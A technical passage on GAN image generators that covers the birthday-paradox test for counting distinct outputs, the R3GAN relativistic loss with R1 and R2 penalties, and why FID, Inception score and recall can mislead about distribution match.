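A group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, so the probability that no two share one of 365 possible birthdays is about $e^{-253/365}$, which is almost exactly ½. The roughly even chance of a shared birthday in such a small group is called the birthday paradox. Conversely, if half of all batches of size $s$ contain a duplicate, then $N \approx s^2/(2\log 2) \approx 0.72\,s^2$. Arora and Zhang use the rounder estimate $s^2$.

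A generator's output varies continuously, so exact duplicates do not occur. The test looks for near-duplicates instead.

1. Generate a batch of $s$ images.
2. Let a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether a person would call any of them the same image.
4. Repeat with new batches to estimate how often a duplicate appears.

For a DCGAN trained on about 200,000 celebrity faces, batches of about 400 generated faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. Squaring the batch size gives an estimate of about 160,000 distinct faces, and a more exact formula gives 115,000. Batches of 640 had duplicates 90% of the time, which implies about 89,000 distinct faces, roughly in line with the first measurement. A mixture of three generators was no more varied. For ALI, a GAN that also learns to map images back to noise, duplicates became this common only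 in batches of about 1,000, which gives about a million distinct faces.

On CIFAR-10, Arora and Zhang tested a stronger GAN one class at a time. Batches of 50 images were enough to find duplicates among cars and frogs, which implies about 1,800 to 2,500 distinct images per class, fewer than the 6,000 real images of each in the dataset. Aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships needed batches of 500. The duplicates did not resemble their nearest training images, so the generators lacked variety but had not memorised the data.

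These estimates depend on the images being about equally likely, as *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out. A generator that produced one particular face in about 1 of every 240 samples, and never repeated any other face, would have duplicates in half of its batches of 400. The test would estimate 160,000 distinct images, although the true number was unlimited. Inspecting the duplicates would reveal the problem, because every pair would show the same face.

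Arora and Zhang give a bound for uneven distributions. If some set of $N$ images has total probability $\rho$, the chance of a duplicate in a sample of $s$ images is at least about $1 - \exp(-s^2\rho^2/2N)$. (Their printed theorem has $\rho$, but it should be $\rho^2$ because both images of a pair must fall in the set.) They also argue that putting a lot of probability on a few images would be a failure.

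They then trained DCGANs on faces with discriminators of different sizes. The estimated number of distinct images grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This matches the theory of Arora and colleagues, in which the stored list has to grow with the discriminator. However, the experiment was small and varied only the network's width. The generators date from 2016 and 2017, and newer designs have done much better on other tests of variety.

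### R3GAN and the relativistic paired loss

R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues published in January 2025, is the clearest recent attempt to fix both instability and missing variety through the loss. Its relativistic, or paired, loss compares each generated sample with a real one:

$$V_{\text{pair}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\ell\big(f(x) - f(G(z))\big)\big], \qquad \ell(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t})$$

The discriminator maximises this value and the generator minimises it. The standard loss trains the discriminator to classify each sample as real or fake, while the paired loss trains it to identify which of two samples is real.

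Huang and colleagues attribute mode collapse to the standard loss's single boundary between real and generated samples. A generator can lower this loss by moving all its samples just past the boundary wherever that is easiest. They cite an earlier proof that the paired loss has no local minima of this kind.

An example with two real points, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two generated points shows the difference. The table gives the value against the best possible discriminator, and lower values are better for the generator.

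| Position of the generated points | Standard loss | Paired loss, fixed partners | Paired loss, random partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at $x_1$ | −0.955 | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| One at $x_1$, one away from the data | −0.693 | −0.347 | −0.173 |
| One at each real point | −1.386 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Under the standard loss, a generator that has collapsed onto $x_1$ can reach $x_2$ only by first making its loss worse. If each generated point always has the same real partner, the paired loss stays flat as the generator moves toward $x_2$, then falls. But training draws new partners for every batch, so the paired loss also gets worse before it improves. The case for the paired loss therefore depends more on experiments than on this argument.

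#### Why the loss needs both R1 and R2

Training with the paired loss alone does not converge. In the Dirac-GAN, the real logit is 0 and the generated logit is $\psi\theta$, so the paired value is $-\log(1 + e^{\psi\theta})$. This equals the standard value plus a constant, so the weights circle exactly as before. Huang and colleagues prove that adding either R1 or R2 gives local convergence, under conditions similar to those of Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin.

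Near the solution, real and generated samples overlap, so penalizing the discriminator's gradient on one set also controls it on the other. Early in training the two sets are far apart, so R1, which penalizes the gradient only at real images, can let the gradient at generated images grow without limit. R2 controls the gradient at generated images directly.

Huang and colleagues tested this on the stacked digits that Metz and colleagues used, which have 1,000 possible combinations. They used a small network without normalisation layers. The last column gives the KL divergence between the generator's proportions of the combinations and the true proportions, which are equal.

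| Loss and penalties | Combinations found | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Standard, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired, R1 only | training diverged | – |
| Standard, R1 only | training diverged | – |

The runs with only R1 diverged early, as the discriminator's slope at generated samples exploded. Varying the penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help. The penalties therefore kept training stable, while the paired loss made the samples more varied. With the standard loss, the generator missed some combinations and made the others in very uneven proportions. Its divergence was 0.927, whereas a generator that made 693 combinations equally often would have a divergence of 0.367.

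With the final R3GAN architecture, the generator produced all 1,000 combinations and the divergence fell to 0.029. Even a perfect generator would score about 0.02 by chance in a sample of 25,600 images, the number Metz and colleagues used. R3GAN therefore produces the combinations in close to the right proportions, but the test does not measure variety within a combination, such as different ways of writing the same three digits.

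#### Image quality

On photographs of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, StyleGAN2 reached an FID of 7.52 after a short training run. Removing its many special techniques raised the FID to 12.46, the new loss lowered it to 11.65, and a modern architecture lowered it to 7.05. Most of the gain came from the architecture, but Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss allowed them to change it. After full training, the resulting model, R3GAN, reached 2.75 on these faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Its FID was 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 2.09 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, where a deeper BigGAN scored 4.06.

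Recall is roughly the share of real images that lie close to some generated image in the feature space of a pretrained network. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, R3GAN's recall was 0.59, compared with 0.48 for the deeper BigGAN and about 0.63 for many diffusion models. The R3GAN experiments did not include larger ImageNet images or text-to-image generation.

*GAS* (Oganov, Bykov and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loss with both penalties to train faster sampling procedures for diffusion models. Those procedures also learn to copy the outputs of the slower sampler, so their success is weaker evidence about whether the adversarial game converges by itself.

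### Why good scores do not show that the distributions are equal

FID passes real and generated images through a pretrained classifier, treats the resulting features as two Gaussians and measures the distance between them. For a single feature it equals

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. The earlier generator that outputs only 1 or −1 has the same mean and standard deviation as a standard Gaussian, so this distance is 0 although the JSD is $\log 2$. FID is blind to any difference between distributions that leaves the means and covariances of the features unchanged, and to any difference between images that the classifier ignores. A generator that had stored the training images would also score almost perfectly against them.

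A GAN can also get a better FID for reasons unrelated to image quality. The classifier used to compute FID was trained on ImageNet, and some GANs, such as StyleGAN-XL, also use an ImageNet-trained network in their discriminator. This lowers their FID without improving the images as judged by people. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL has a slightly better FID than R3GAN (1.85 against 1.96) but lower recall (0.47 against 0.57).

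A GAN's images can get a higher Inception score than real photographs. Held-out ImageNet images at 128 by 128 pixels score 166. Brock and colleagues raised BigGAN's score from 99 to 206 by drawing the noise from a narrower range after training, which gives more typical images and less variety. The FID rose from 8.7 to 25, so the generated distribution moved further from the data. Milder narrowing improved both scores, so the noise distribution used in training did not give the best FID.

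Scores and human judgement can also disagree. Lin and colleagues considered FID and similar scores less accurate than their user studies. *Three-Body Scattering for Generative Modeling* (2026) describes a case where further training reduced the visible block and grid patterns in the images but worsened all three overall scores. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) therefore adds recall and CMMD, a distance less biased than FID, to its comparisons, but both also compare finite samples through a pretrained network.

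Published scores are also weak evidence of whether training settled. Li and colleagues evaluated ROAD every 500 steps and reported the weights with the best FID. Brock and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues, used weights saved before their models got worse. Both groups also generated images with a running average of the generator's weights, and the discriminator never trained against that averaged network. A run that collapses soon after its best checkpoint can therefore have the same published FID as a run that converges.
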